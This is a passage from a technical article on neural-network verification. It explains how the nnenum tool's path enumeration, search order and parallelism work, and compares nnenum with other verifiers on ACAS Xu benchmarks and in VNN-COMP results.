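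Verifiers can also refine an approximation without splitting. In *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) select some neurons and tighten their bounds with LPs or with mixed-integer linear programs, which can represent a ReLU exactly. On images, their method took 14 minutes for a network with nine layers of 200 neurons, while a competing method didn't finish in several days. In *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis*, Ladner and Althoff instead adjust the approximation's precision automatically, without ever splitting the set.

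The method in Franz Link's bachelor's thesis at RWTH Aachen is closer to nnenum. It starts with relaxed star sets and switches to exact computation where a relaxation has introduced a false counterexample, which can be faster than exact analysis alone. Researchers still often use this general approach, abstraction refinement, to deal with the computational complexity of verification, according to *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026).

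### Searching for counterexamples directly

Better approximations help only when all or part of a network's input set is safe. If a set contains a counterexample, its approximation must fail, however tight it is. If nnenum relied on splits alone, it would have to keep splitting on an unsafe network until an exact set reached U or a candidate from a failed approximation turned out to be a real counterexample.

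An adversarial attack can be much quicker. It looks for a bad input by following the gradient, which measures how the output changes when each input changes slightly. According to Bak's page, nnenum can add several attacks from the Foolbox library to its search. Finding a bad input settles the question immediately. If the attacks fail, the search for a proof continues, because a bad input may still exist.

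In the earlier two-neuron network, outputs of 1.5 or more now count as unsafe. At the input (0.2, 0.1), both neurons are on and y = 2x₁ = 0.4. The gradient is (2, 0), so the attack increases x₁ until it reaches the edge of the square at (1, 0.1), where y = 2 and the network is therefore unsafe. But if the attack starts at (−0.5, 0), both neurons are off and the gradient is zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. Trying other starting points or other kinds of attack reduces the chance of getting stuck.

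In DeepSplit, when an LP finds that the overapproximation overlaps the unsafe set, Henriksen and Lomuscio run the network on the input the LP returns. If this input isn't a counterexample, they start a gradient search from it, moving the point back into the input box whenever it leaves. DeepSplit splits only if this search also fails.

Path enumeration can also find violations without attacks. Teuber and colleagues gave NNEquiv 900 input sets on which two networks were known to disagree, with two minutes for each, and it found a disagreement in 890. MILPEquiv, which encodes the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear program, found 305, or 315 without its slow initial calculation of neuron bounds. Teuber and colleagues think MILPEquiv spent most of its time finding a first feasible solution, because it has to choose whether each ReLU is on or off. NNEquiv determines this automatically as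 it propagates sets.

However, the test was easier than it looks. Each disagreement came from random sampling and was then placed at the centre of the input set, so running both networks on the centre would have solved all 900 cases. The results show that path enumeration reaches counterexamples faster than that mixed-integer encoding, but not that it beats sampling or a gradient attack.

### Images and convolutional layers

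Image classifiers usually contain convolutional layers, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position in an image. A convolution is an affine map, so a star set can pass through it exactly, but writing it as an ordinary matrix would be wasteful. A layer that turns a 32 × 32 colour image into 32 channels of the same size has 3,072 inputs and 32,768 outputs. Its matrix would have about 100 million entries, while a convolution with 3 × 3 grids has only 864 distinct weights, apart from biases.

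ImageStars avoid building this matrix. Tran, Bak and others introduced them in 2020 as star sets whose centre and generators are images instead of lists of numbers. The polytope P is the same as before:

image = C + α₁V₁ + … + αₚVₚ,  with α in P

For any affine layer f, the new centre is f(C) and each new generator is f(Vᵢ) − f(0). Subtracting f(0) removes the bias, which the centre already includes. The program therefore needs to run the layer on only p + 2 images, and the result is exact.

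For example, take an image with three pixels in a row and a layer that subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour from it and adds 0.5. Let C = (0.2, 0.6, 0.4) and let the only generator be V = (0, 0.1, 0), so that only the middle pixel varies. Then

f(C) = (0.1, 0.7)  and  f(V) − f(0) = (0.4, 0.6) − (0.5, 0.5) = (−0.1, 0.1)

The outputs are (0.1 − 0.1α, 0.7 + 0.1α). With α = 1, the middle pixel is 0.7, and applying the layer directly gives the same output, (0, 0.8).

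This lets nnenum use existing software for the layers. In *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) explain that the ImageStar method allows sets to pass quickly through layers that the ONNX runtime supports, including convolutions with arbitrary parameters. nnenum therefore doesn't need separate code for each variant of a convolution. The formula applies only to affine layers, so ReLUs still need the tests, relaxations and splits described above.

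Max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small patch of an image, are not affine. Müller and colleagues report that in 2022 nnenum began using code from DNNV, another verification tool, to turn them into several ReLU layers. This works because

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

A patch of four pixels needs three such steps, one for each pair and one to compare the two results. Each step can add an undecided neuron when the set doesn't determine which pixel is larger. The conversion made it possible to analyse more networks, including VGGNET, a family of large image classifiers. One member, VGG-16, has more than 10 million neurons, according to Bak's slides.

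ImageStars make the affine layers of such a network manageable, but they don't reduce the number of generators. If every pixel of the 32 × 32 colour image can vary independently, the star set starts with 3,072 generators. After the convolution described above, these contain about 100 million numbers, as many as the matrix the program avoided. Every triangle relaxation adds another generator. Large networks are therefore much easier to handle when only a few pixels vary, or when the changes are so small that the input to almost every ReLU keeps the same sign.

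## In what order, and on how many cores, are paths explored?

The waiting list in the path enumeration loop can hold thousands of star sets, and the program has to choose which one to process next. The sets form a tree in which the input set is the root, each split is a fork, and each finished path is a leaf. In exact analysis, the order of exploration can't change this tree, so verifying a safe network takes the same splits in any order. However, the order affects how soon the program finds a counterexample and how much memory it needs.

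### Breadth-first and depth-first search

Breadth-first search always processes next the set that has made the least progress through the network, the one with the lowest layer and neuron number, while depth-first search picks the set that has made the most. Tran and colleagues work layer by layer, which is close to breadth-first search. Bak and colleagues tried depth-first search because it is more common in model checking, the verification of finite-state machines.

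Breadth-first search compares sets with the unsafe set only after all of them have passed the last layer. Suppose every path in a tree has 19 splits, which gives 524,288 paths, slightly more than property 2 has on network 4-2. Breadth-first search makes 524,287 splits before its first comparison, while depth-first search makes 19. If the first path is unsafe, depth-first search can stop there.

Bak and colleagues compared the two orders on the same 180 ACAS Xu instances as the sign tests, again with a ten-minute limit, using the simplest test, Copy. Breadth-first search finished 90 instances and depth-first search finished 124. The 90 were all the instances of properties 3 and 4. Depth-first search finished those too, and the 34 it added were all unsafe instances of property 2. Some of the times, in seconds, were:

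| Property and network | Result | Breadth-first | Depth-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property 3, network 1-1 | Safe | 561 | 526 |
| Property 3, network 3-2 | Safe | 578 | 537 |
| Property 4, network 1-1 | Safe | 149 | 150 |
| Property 3, network 1-7 | Unsafe | 8 | 0.7 |
| Property 2, network 2-2 | Unsafe | over 600 | 0.7 |
| Property 2, network 2-7 | Unsafe | over 600 | 506 |
| Property 2, network 5-3 | Unsafe | over 600 | over 600 |

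The order made little difference on safe instances. On the eleven that took breadth-first search more than 100 seconds, the breadth-first and depth-first times differed by at most 8%. On network 2-2, depth-first search found a violation almost as soon as the program started.

Depth-first search still timed out on five of the 39 networks that violate property 2. How quickly it finds a counterexample can depend on which child it explores first after a split. Both children are at the same neuron, so the rule doesn't determine their order. In the published pseudocode, the "on" child goes onto the list last, so a last-in, first-out list would follow the "on" side first. If that side is safe, the program must finish exploring it before reaching a counterexample on the other side.

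Later verifiers try to choose a better order. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) presents Oliva, which first visits the subproblems that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. If there is none, Oliva still visits the same subproblems, but in a different order, so it shouldn't be much slower. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) adapts the order during the search, in the style of Monte Carlo tree search, which balances promising branches against less explored ones. Such methods lose some of depth-first search's memory advantage because they can leave many branches unfinished while they work on others.

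### How much memory does each order need?

In depth-first search, the waiting list contains at most one set for each split on the current path, namely the child that the program hasn't explored yet. For an ACAS Xu network, that means at most 300 sets. In breadth-first search, the list eventually contains a set for every path.

For the 484,555 paths of property 2 on ACAS Xu network 4-2, breadth-first search would need roughly 1.8 gigabytes of memory, while depth-first search would need a few megabytes at most. A star set in a hidden layer needs 50 numbers for the centre and 250 for the generator matrix. If its polytope has 29 inequalities, they add 174 numbers (five coefficients and a constant each). At eight bytes per number, the set takes about 3.8 kilobytes, not counting the witness point or Python overhead.

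On larger trees, memory can determine whether the analysis finishes. For property 7, nnenum explored hundreds of millions of paths on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. Storing 100 million sets of the same size would take about 380 gigabytes. Tran and colleagues ran out of memory on a digit-recognition network with only 140 neurons, because their exact analysis produced too many sets when they allowed each pixel to vary by more than 0.0058.

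### Sharing the tree between workers

Several workers (threads that each run the loop on their own) can explore different branches of the tree in parallel because the branches are independent. Each record contains everything the program needs to continue from that point, and work in one branch doesn't affect the sets in another.

Tran and colleagues already used this independence, but one layer at a time. Their program distributes the sets that enter a layer among the cores and collects the results before starting the next layer. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) does the same for convolutional networks. On property 3 and network 2-8, ten cores reduced the time from 790 seconds to 80, nearly a tenfold speedup. With 90 cores, the program took 31 seconds, only 2.6 times as fast as with ten.

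The layer-by-layer scheme probably explains much of this. Only one set enters the first layer, so one core does all the work there. At the end of every layer, cores that have finished must wait for the slowest one. This instance also has only 421 output sets, fewer than five for each of the 90 cores.

nnenum doesn't make workers wait for each other at the end of a layer. Its parallel version works as follows:

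1. Each worker keeps its own list of star sets and runs the path enumeration loop on it.
2. From time to time, the workers record the lengths of their lists in a shared data structure.
3. If a worker has run out of sets, the others move some of theirs to a shared global queue.
4. The idle worker takes a set from the queue and explores the branch below it.

Bak and colleagues call this work stealing, although busy workers give sets away rather than having them taken. A worker usually uses only its own list, so it rarely has to wait for access to shared data. Sharing also balances the work when branches differ in size. One side of a split may lead to three paths and the other to 100,000, and the program can't know this in advance, so a fixed division of the tree could leave most workers idle while one finished the largest branch.

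Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, also runs on several CPU cores. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) describes how it repeatedly partitions a problem, either by dividing the input region or by splitting on ReLUs, and solves the parts in parallel. In the configuration that Bak and colleagues used, Marabou initially spends up to five seconds on each part, then divides the parts that take longer and raises the time limit by half. nnenum needs no separate partitioning step, because exact analysis has to make every split anyway.

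### The scaling experiment

To measure the speedup from more cores, Bak and colleagues chose an instance that took long enough for startup time not to matter, property 2 on network 4-2. In an earlier evaluation, every tool had either run out of memory on it or failed to finish within 55 minutes. The researchers ran it on a laptop with six physical cores and a rented Amazon server with 48.

With one thread, the laptop took 655 seconds to explore the 484,555 paths. The server took about 15 seconds with all its cores, or roughly 32,000 paths per second. On both machines, doubling the number of cores roughly halved the time until every physical core was in use. (Dividing 655 by 15 gives a speedup of 44, but this compares two different machines, and the server was the faster one.)

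Hyperthreading added much less. It lets one physical core run two threads, so the laptop appears to have 12 cores and the server 96. But the two threads share the core's arithmetic units, so the second helps mainly when the first is waiting, for example on data from memory.

Even with all the cores busy, nnenum spent about 90% of the computation time propagating sets and the rest on tasks such as managing shared data. Bak and colleagues therefore expected further gains from more cores. One instance with nearly half a million paths can't show how well smaller or less balanced trees would scale, but their laptop results cover many more cases. On safe instances that took one thread more than 100 seconds, 12 threads were between 4.4 and 5.1 times as fast, reasonably close to the number of physical cores, six. The parallel version also finished the 14 instances of property 1 that had exceeded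 ten minutes with a single thread. The slowest, network 4-6, took 408 seconds.

The speedup has several limits. The search starts with a single set and needs at least six levels of splits to produce enough sets for 48 workers. Some workers may run out of sets near the end, when few branches remain. For very short runs, starting Python takes most of the time, and 12 threads were sometimes slightly slower than one.

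The growth of the tree is a more basic limit. Each additional neuron that splits every set doubles the number of paths, so even a perfect 48-fold speedup offsets fewer than six such neurons (2⁶ = 64). Parallel search makes a manageable tree much faster to explore, but it can't offset the growth in paths that comes with larger input regions or networks.

### Why parallel search is less predictable on unsafe networks

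On an unsafe network, several workers can do more than divide the same work. They search different parts of the tree at once, and the whole search ends when one of them finds a counterexample. The gain can therefore be larger than the number of workers, or there can be no gain at all. These times, in seconds, are for the fastest exact version on the laptop:

| Property and network | Result | One thread | 12 threads |
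|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1, network 2-2 | Safe | 599 | 119 |
| Property 2, network 4-2 | Safe | 597 | 125 |
| Property 2, network 2-9 | Unsafe | 94 | 2 |
| Property 2, network 1-3 | Unsafe | 26 | 21 |
| Property 2, network 3-6 | Unsafe | 2 | 5 |

On network 2-9, 12 threads were 47 times as fast as one. The single depth-first search evidently spent most of its 94 seconds in safe branches, while one of the 12 threads started near a violation. On network 3-6, the single thread reached a violation quickly, and sharing the sets probably changed the search order for the worse. Such differences are a poor measure of the parallel code's efficiency, so safe instances test scaling better.

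### CPU cores and GPUs

Many newer verifiers run their searches on a GPU. They typically use branch and bound, which splits a problem into subproblems and computes approximate bounds for each. A GPU can do thousands of calculations at once if it applies the same operations to many pieces of data. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that bound propagation can run in parallel across subproblems, which makes efficient GPU versions possible. The verifier stacks the subproblems into large arrays and passes the whole batch through the network at once. It then discards the subproblems it has proved safe and splits the others to form new batches.

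nnenum's exact search is harder to arrange in this way. Its workers are usually at different neurons, and their star sets have different numbers of inequalities. The simplex method also takes a different number of steps for each LP, with each step depending on the one before. CPU cores handle such irregular work well because each can follow its own sequence of instructions.

Verifiers designed for GPUs therefore avoid LPs where they can. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, use zonotopes and only matrix operations, so that a GPU can process whole batches of subproblems. They measured their verifier's average time on two ACAS Xu properties with different batch sizes, in seconds:

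| Subproblems per batch | Property 1, CPU | Property 1, GPU | Property 3, CPU | Property 3, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6 | 37.5 | 6.5 | 12.4 |
| 128 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 1,024 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 5.7 | 1.8 |

When processing one subproblem at a time, the GPU was much slower than the CPU. It was clearly faster only with large batches, and even then it beat the best CPU time by a factor of only about two to three. ACAS Xu networks are small, so a GPU may help more on networks with larger matrices.

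The method also needs far fewer subproblems than exact analysis has paths. It averaged 406 subproblems on property 1, while exact analysis of that property on network 4-2 has to follow 484,555 paths, the same ones as for property 2. So much of the advantage of such verifiers comes from proving large parts of the tree safe at once rather than from the GPU. The overapproximations in nnenum also do this.

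Batching brings back some of the drawbacks of breadth-first search. Filling a batch of 1,024 takes at least ten levels of splits, and the program has to keep all those subproblems in memory. *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (2023) uses a GPU to process each level of the tree in parallel. It measures how much of the input region violates a property, so it can't stop at the first counterexample and loses nothing by working level by level. But limited GPU memory makes networks with many inputs or very wide layers difficult to handle.

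VNN-COMP entrants choose between machines of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that nnenum ran on a machine with 64 virtual CPUs and no GPU. A virtual CPU on these machines is normally one hyperthread, so nnenum had about 32 physical cores. Ten of the 13 tools ran instead on a machine with 32 virtual CPUs and a GPU. One of the ten was vibecheck, a newer verifier that Bak co-wrote, which handles splitting with a branch-and-bound solver on the GPU.

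## How did the optimized method compare with other verifiers in 2020?

Bak and colleagues compared nnenum with four other verifiers in 2020. They ran nnenum only in its exact mode, with depth-first search, witness points, the zonotope prefilter, early sign tests and Contract-Simple, using 12 threads on a six-core laptop. Each tool had ten minutes for each of the 180 instances of properties 1 to 4 in the ACAS Xu benchmarks.

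### The four competitors

**Marabou**, like its predecessor Reluplex, extends the simplex method by allowing a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent until a later repair. In Reluplex, Katz and colleagues split a ReLU only after five repairs, so many ReLUs never needed a split. On property 8, the search reached at most 69 nested splits in a network with 300 ReLUs.

**Neurify** starts with an overapproximation and refines it. As Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) explain in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, it encloses each undecided ReLU between two parallel lines, which bounds the network's outputs by linear functions of its inputs. An LP then checks whether these bounds allow an unsafe output. If they do, Neurify runs the network on the LP's solution. If the solution isn't a real counterexample, Neurify splits the undecided neuron with the greatest estimated influence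 on the output and repeats the check for each case.

**NNV** runs the original star-set version of path enumeration. Bak and colleagues also tested NNV's approximate mode, which covers all the outputs with a single star set.

**ERAN**, from ETH Zurich, first pushes a zonotope through the network. If this doesn't prove the property, ERAN uses the bounds it has already computed to encode the problem as a mixed-integer linear program and passes it to Gurobi. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* describes this method.

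### Properties 1 to 4

Only nnenum finished all 180 instances. ERAN is missing from the table below because, at the time, it supported only property 9.

| Property | nnenum finished, of 45 | Neurify finished | Marabou finished | NNV (exact) finished | Neurify faster than nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 15 | 0 | 45 |
| 2 | 45 | 38 | 24 | 0 | 34 |
| 3 | 45 | 45 | 32 | 45 | 31 |
| 4 | 45 | 45 | 41 | 45 | 37 |
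| All | 180 | 173 | 112 | 90 | 147 |

Neurify was faster on most instances, although it didn't finish them all. On property 1, it took 281 seconds in total, compared with 4,695 for nnenum. Bak and colleagues call Neurify the clear winner there, because the outputs stay far enough from the unsafe set for coarse bounds to prove the property.

Property 1 isn't trivial for approximate methods. NNV's single-set mode proved only 68 of the 180 instances. In their NNV paper, Tran and colleagues report that this mode proved 29 instances of property 3 and 32 of property 4. If those 61 are among the 68, only seven were instances of properties 1 and 2. Neurify probably did much better on property 1 because it could split when its first bounds were too loose. The instances that NNV's approximate mode could prove were also easy for exact analysis. Among these, the approximate mode saved the most time on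 property 3 with network 3-3, where it took 1.2 seconds and exact enumeration took 3.1.

When they excluded property 1, Bak and colleagues found that nnenum finished more instances than Neurify at time limits above about two seconds. Within one minute, nnenum finished 133 of the remaining 135 instances and Neurify finished 125.

nnenum and Neurify both needed roughly three seconds or more on 16 instances, counting timeouts. nnenum was faster on nine of these and Neurify on six, with one tie after rounding. Neurify's six wins were all by less than a factor of three, while nnenum's were often much larger. On property 3 with network 4-2, for example, nnenum took 4 seconds and Neurify took 97.

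Neurify's times varied widely on the 39 networks that violate property 2. It found a counterexample within 0.2 seconds on 29 of them, took between 3 and 52 seconds on five, and timed out on the other five. This fits its method, because the search ends immediately if an early LP solution happens to be a real counterexample, but otherwise may need many splits. nnenum found all 39 violations, taking between 0.8 and 24 seconds for each.

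The two remaining timeouts were on networks 3-3 and 4-2, which nnenum proved safe for property 2 in 83 and 125 seconds. According to Wang and colleagues, a rounding bug made Reluplex return false counterexamples to this property on two safe networks. This may explain why Katz and colleagues reported one more violation than Bak and colleagues found on the 36 networks that both groups tested.

The optimizations made nnenum much faster than NNV. On property 3 with network 1-1, nnenum took 12 seconds, while NNV took 564. The difference was greatest on unsafe instances of property 2, where NNV always ran out of time. On network 2-2, nnenum found a violation in 0.8 seconds, so it was at least 750 times as fast. Much of that gain came from depth-first search.

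### Properties 5 to 10

For the other properties, which each concern a single network, Bak and colleagues allowed runs longer than ten minutes. They also split property 6 into two cases because its input set consists of two boxes. The times below are in seconds, and a dash means the tool gave no result.

| Property | Result | nnenum | Neurify | NNV (exact) | Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Safe | 13 | 12 | 671 | 1,969 |
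| 6.1 | Safe | 67 | 3 | 6,230 | 12,425 |
| 6.2 | Safe | 76 | 1 | 7,612 | 17,755 |
| 7 | Unsafe | 5,948 | 804 | — | — |
| 8 | Unsafe | 0.7 | 64 | — | — |
| 9 | Safe | 88 | 393 | 12,576 | 15,235 |
| 10 | Safe | 12 | 1 | 457 | 2,795 |

nnenum's best result on a safe network was for property 9, where it followed all 338,600 paths in 88 seconds. ERAN took 318 seconds and Neurify took 393. NNV followed the same number of paths but needed about three and a half hours. Bak and colleagues point out that, without their optimizations, path enumeration would have seemed to work worse on this property than the methods ERAN and Neurify use.

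On the other safe cases, Neurify was either about as fast as nnenum or much faster. It took 3 seconds on property 6.1, while nnenum took 67.

The two unsafe cases are weaker evidence because the time to find a violation depends on the search order, and a different order could have changed nnenum's time on either one considerably. Property 7 requires that the network never advise a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. nnenum took 99 minutes to find a violation, and Neurify took 13. Property 8 requires that, when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the network either repeat that advisory or report "clear of conflict". nnenum found a violation in 0.7 seconds, almost all of which was Python's startup time, while Reluplex took about 11 hours.

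### How fair was the comparison?

nnenum's Python startup time of about 0.6 seconds affected the easy instances most. Neurify could verify each of about 80 instances in less time than that. On property 4, nnenum took about 62 seconds in total, including roughly 27 seconds of startup, while Neurify took 29. Startup made almost no difference on property 1, where nnenum averaged more than 100 seconds per network.

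Using GLPK may also have put nnenum at a disadvantage against ERAN, which used Gurobi. The choice of solver matters less in the comparison with Neurify, which used another free solver, lp_solve, for linear constraints. Neurify also rounded outward, which nnenum did not.

Before analysing property 9, ERAN divided the input box into 6,300 smaller regions, a number its developers had set specifically for this property. Smaller regions make the approximations tighter, but too many would waste time. ERAN's 318 seconds don't include the time it took to find a good number, which nobody measured. This omission gives ERAN an advantage in the comparison, because nnenum needed no such setting.

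Neurify would probably have succeeded on at least some of its seven failed instances if the time limit had been longer than ten minutes. Wang and colleagues had no timeouts in their own ACAS Xu tests with a one-hour limit, although they used a different computer and didn't test exactly the same instances.

Marabou's settings may also have affected the comparison. Bak and colleagues followed its developers' recommendations and used its parallel divide-and-conquer mode with 12 workers. But when Tran and colleagues tested Marabou on four cores, this mode took 111,880 seconds on property 3, compared with 19,466 seconds for the ordinary mode. Even the latter averaged more than seven minutes per network, so changing modes would have done little to close the gap with nnenum, which averaged about two seconds on different hardware.

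Results from different papers are even harder to compare. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* reports 227 seconds for ERAN on property 9, less than a quarter of the time Wang and colleagues had published for Neurify. When Bak and colleagues ran both tools on the same laptop, ERAN was only about 1.2 times as fast.

### Did nnenum overfit to ACAS Xu?

Bak and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overfitted their optimizations to these benchmarks, which is a more serious limitation. They decided which ideas worked by timing them on the same 180 instances they later used to compare the tools. Some of those decisions could turn out differently on other benchmarks. For example, Contract-Simple beat Contract-LP on networks with five inputs, but it might not on networks with hundreds.

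"Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks" argues that its benchmarks are fairly general because they include safe and unsafe cases, with original verification times ranging from seconds to days. Other control networks are also expected to have a similar size and number of inputs. Testing many more benchmarks would have been difficult, since the measurements already took over five days.

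Bak and colleagues didn't use properties 5 to 10 in the published tests of each optimization, so these properties provide a partial check on whether the optimizations help beyond the first four. The optimizations did help on the safe cases, where nnenum remained far faster than NNV and Marabou. However, nnenum was faster than Neurify on only two of the seven cases in the table. All seven use ACAS Xu networks, so they don't test how well the optimizations work on other kinds of network.

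The competing tools may also have benefited from tuning on ACAS Xu. Katz and colleagues used these networks as their main case study, and ERAN's 6,300 regions are an extreme example of tuning. Of these tools, Neurify had the broadest published tests, since Wang and colleagues also ran it on image classifiers, malware detectors with 545,334 inputs and a self-driving network with more than 10,000 ReLUs. Bak and colleagues thought path enumeration was the wrong approach for large perception networks, which have too many paths.

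### Did refinement methods have room to improve?

Bak and colleagues concluded that methods which approximate first and refine later still had significant room to improve, since listing every path could sometimes beat them.

There is a good theoretical reason to believe that a refinement method slower than exact analysis can be improved. If it splits neurons in the same order as nnenum, its failed approximations must take more time than the successful ones save. If it uses a different order, as Neurify does, it can also lose time on ghost splits.

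They wrote that enumeration was sometimes faster even with millions of paths, but the path counts they published for cases where nnenum beat Neurify were under half a million, at 338,600 for property 9 and 484,555 for property 2 on network 4-2. On property 7, where nnenum followed hundreds of millions of paths, Neurify was more than seven times as fast.

Later results support the conclusion. *ERAN*, a later version of the tool's online documentation by ETH Zurich's SRI Lab, lists complete verification times for all ten properties. Property 9 took 9 seconds, compared with 318 in the 2020 test, and property 7 took 83. The average for property 1 was 15.5 seconds per network, while nnenum's exact mode had averaged 104. The lab probably used a ten-core desktop processor, as it did for other fully connected networks, but faster hardware alone is unlikely to explain a 35-fold improvement on property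 9.

On properties 2 to 4, the newer ERAN was no faster overall than nnenum's exact mode had been in 2020. ERAN averaged 11.4, 1.9 and 1.1 seconds, while nnenum had averaged about 9.4, 2.1 and 1.4. These small differences mean little because the timings came from different computers. Exact enumeration was therefore already competitive on these properties, and refinement methods brought the largest improvements where there were very many paths.

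Marabou's developers also came to rely more on approximations. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) computes bounds for the whole network by default, using methods similar to DeepPoly and CROWN. A separate change cut the running time of its simplex solver by more than half. By then, Bak had also added approximation to nnenum.

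## How did nnenum do in VNN-COMP?

VNN-COMP, the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has tested nnenum on many networks besides ACAS Xu, with approximation switched on. nnenum came eighth in 2021, fourth in 2022, sixth in 2025 and eleventh in 2026. It had the highest score on ACAS Xu in 2021 and 2022, but it solved few instances on several image benchmarks and didn't enter others.

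### How does the competition work?

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Whoever proposes a benchmark also sets its time limits, which normally add up to at most six hours. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances (the usual 180 plus one for each of properties 5 to 10), so each gets 116 seconds, compared with ten minutes in most of Bak's 2020 experiments.

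The first competition, in 2020, was informal. As Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, explain, participants tested their own tools and reported the results. Since 2021, the organizers have run every tool themselves on rented Amazon machines of similar cost, about $3 an hour at the time. They also standardized the file formats, with ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for properties. The main scoring rules have changed several times:

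| | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 10 points, or 1 for a violation that simple tests can find | 10 points | 10 points |
| Speed bonus | 2 points for the fastest tool, 1 for the second | Same as 2021 | None |
| Incorrect answer | −100 points | −100 points | −150 points |
| Counterexample required | No | Yes | Yes |
| Machines to choose from | CPU or GPU | Five types | Three types |

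A tool's score on a benchmark is its points as a percentage of the best tool's points, and its overall score is the sum of these percentages over all benchmarks. Every benchmark therefore has the same weight. In 2026, safeNLP's 1,080 text-classifier instances counted as much as VGGNet16's 18 instances. A tool scores zero on a benchmark it doesn't enter, so tools that support many kinds of network have a large advantage.

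When the scoring included a speed bonus, the organizers measured each tool's startup time on tiny networks and subtracted it from the tool's run times. Without this correction, nnenum would have gained several seconds on some competitors. In 2021 it took 1.0 second to start, while α,β-CROWN, that year's winner, took 6.1. The organizers also counted all times below one second as one second.

Disagreements between tools were hard to settle in 2021 because the tools didn't have to supply counterexamples. In the published benchmark scores, the organizers counted an answer as wrong only if a single tool disagreed with all the others, and they ignored instances with less clear disagreements. Since 2022, counterexamples have settled such cases.

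The organizers tightened this rule in 2026, after rounding caused problems in 2025. According to Ladner and colleagues, the input must now satisfy the property's conditions exactly. If the network's output misses the unsafe set by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample doesn't count against tools that answered "safe".

### Were the 2020 results as good as Bak reported?

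Bak writes on the tool's web page that nnenum was the only entrant in 2020 to verify all the ACAS Xu benchmarks, and that each took under ten seconds. Exact analysis on a laptop had taken up to 408 seconds on property 1 and 99 minutes on property 7.

Participants used their own computers in 2020, so hardware may explain part of the improvement, but probably not all of it. On property 2 and network 4-2, a server with 48 cores was about eight times as fast as the laptop. A similar speedup would reduce 408 seconds to about 50, still five times the limit that Bak reports. Unless the competition machine was far larger than that server, much of the remaining improvement must have come from the approximations and attacks that Bak had added.

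The 2021 results show the same thing on standard hardware. Bak and colleagues published the times for property 2 on network 4-2 as an example of the scoring. nnenum proved the property in 6.4 seconds, not counting startup, while exact analysis had needed about 15 seconds on the 48-core server. The other tools that finished were Venus (10.5 seconds), VeriNet (41.1), OVAL (62.5) and α,β-CROWN (64.8). nnenum got 12 points, Venus 11 and the other three 10 each.

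nnenum's claim to have been the only tool to solve everything is harder to confirm from later years. In 2021, it got credit for 185 of the 186 instances, as did VeriNet, OVAL and α,β-CROWN. All four had credit for 138 safe instances and 47 violations. They may all have failed on the same hard instance, or the organizers may have ignored one on which tools disagreed. In 2022, nnenum solved all 186 and no other tool did, although only four tools appear in that year's ACAS Xu results.

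Bak also describes nnenum as one of the best tools on the 2020 benchmarks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The 2021 competition reused the three MNIST networks, but this time nnenum came eighth out of ten on them. On a benchmark that combined two CIFAR-10 networks from 2020 with a larger one, it solved 75 instances, while α,β-CROWN solved 190 and OVAL 187.

### 2021: first on ACAS Xu, eighth overall

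For 2021, Bak added support for VNN-LIB files and tuned some of the time limits for linear programs on ACAS Xu. nnenum entered three of the eight scored benchmarks:

| Benchmark | nnenum solved | α,β-CROWN solved | nnenum's score | α,β-CROWN's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 185 | 185 | 100.0 | 90.7 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 47 | 70 | 66.3 | 100.0 |
| OVAL21 (CIFAR-10, convolutional) | 3 | 14 | 18.3 | 89.0 |

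nnenum won on ACAS Xu only because of the speed bonus. It was the fastest tool, or tied for fastest, on 155 instances, while VeriNet was fastest on 117 and α,β-CROWN on 67. Under the rules used since 2025, all four tools with 185 correct answers would have shared first place.

Many of the ACAS Xu violations were also easy to find. A baseline called randgen, which only tried random inputs, found 28 of the 47. Those 28 earned one point each in 2021, so the result mostly reflects how quickly tools could prove instances safe.

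nnenum scored 184.6 overall, and α,β-CROWN scored 779.7. Better results on the three benchmarks would not have changed nnenum's place much, because three perfect scores would have totaled 300, and Marabou finished fifth with 339.

nnenum skipped five benchmarks, partly because it didn't support their layers. One benchmark used residual networks, which add the output of an earlier layer to that of a later one. Others included sigmoid activations or max-pooling. But the remaining two used only ReLU networks without residual connections. One of these had convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, and the other had networks for looking up database records, stored in files of up to 336 MB.

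### 2022: fourth place and a wider range of networks

Bak's main addition in 2022 was the conversion of max-pooling layers into ReLU layers, which let nnenum analyse VGGNet16. The competition had 13 benchmark scores that year, and nnenum contributed to nine of them. The table also includes the two unscored benchmarks, with the number of inputs that can vary and the number of instances each tool solved, from the results that Müller and colleagues report:

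| Benchmark | Inputs | nnenum solved | α,β-CROWN solved | nnenum's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component lifetime (Collins RUL CNN) | 2–200 | 61 | 60 | 100.0 |
| Probability densities | 3–14 | 36 | 36 | 100.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4–8 | 294 | 296 | 98.7 |
| VGGNet16 | 1–95,000 | 12 | 15 | 72.2 |
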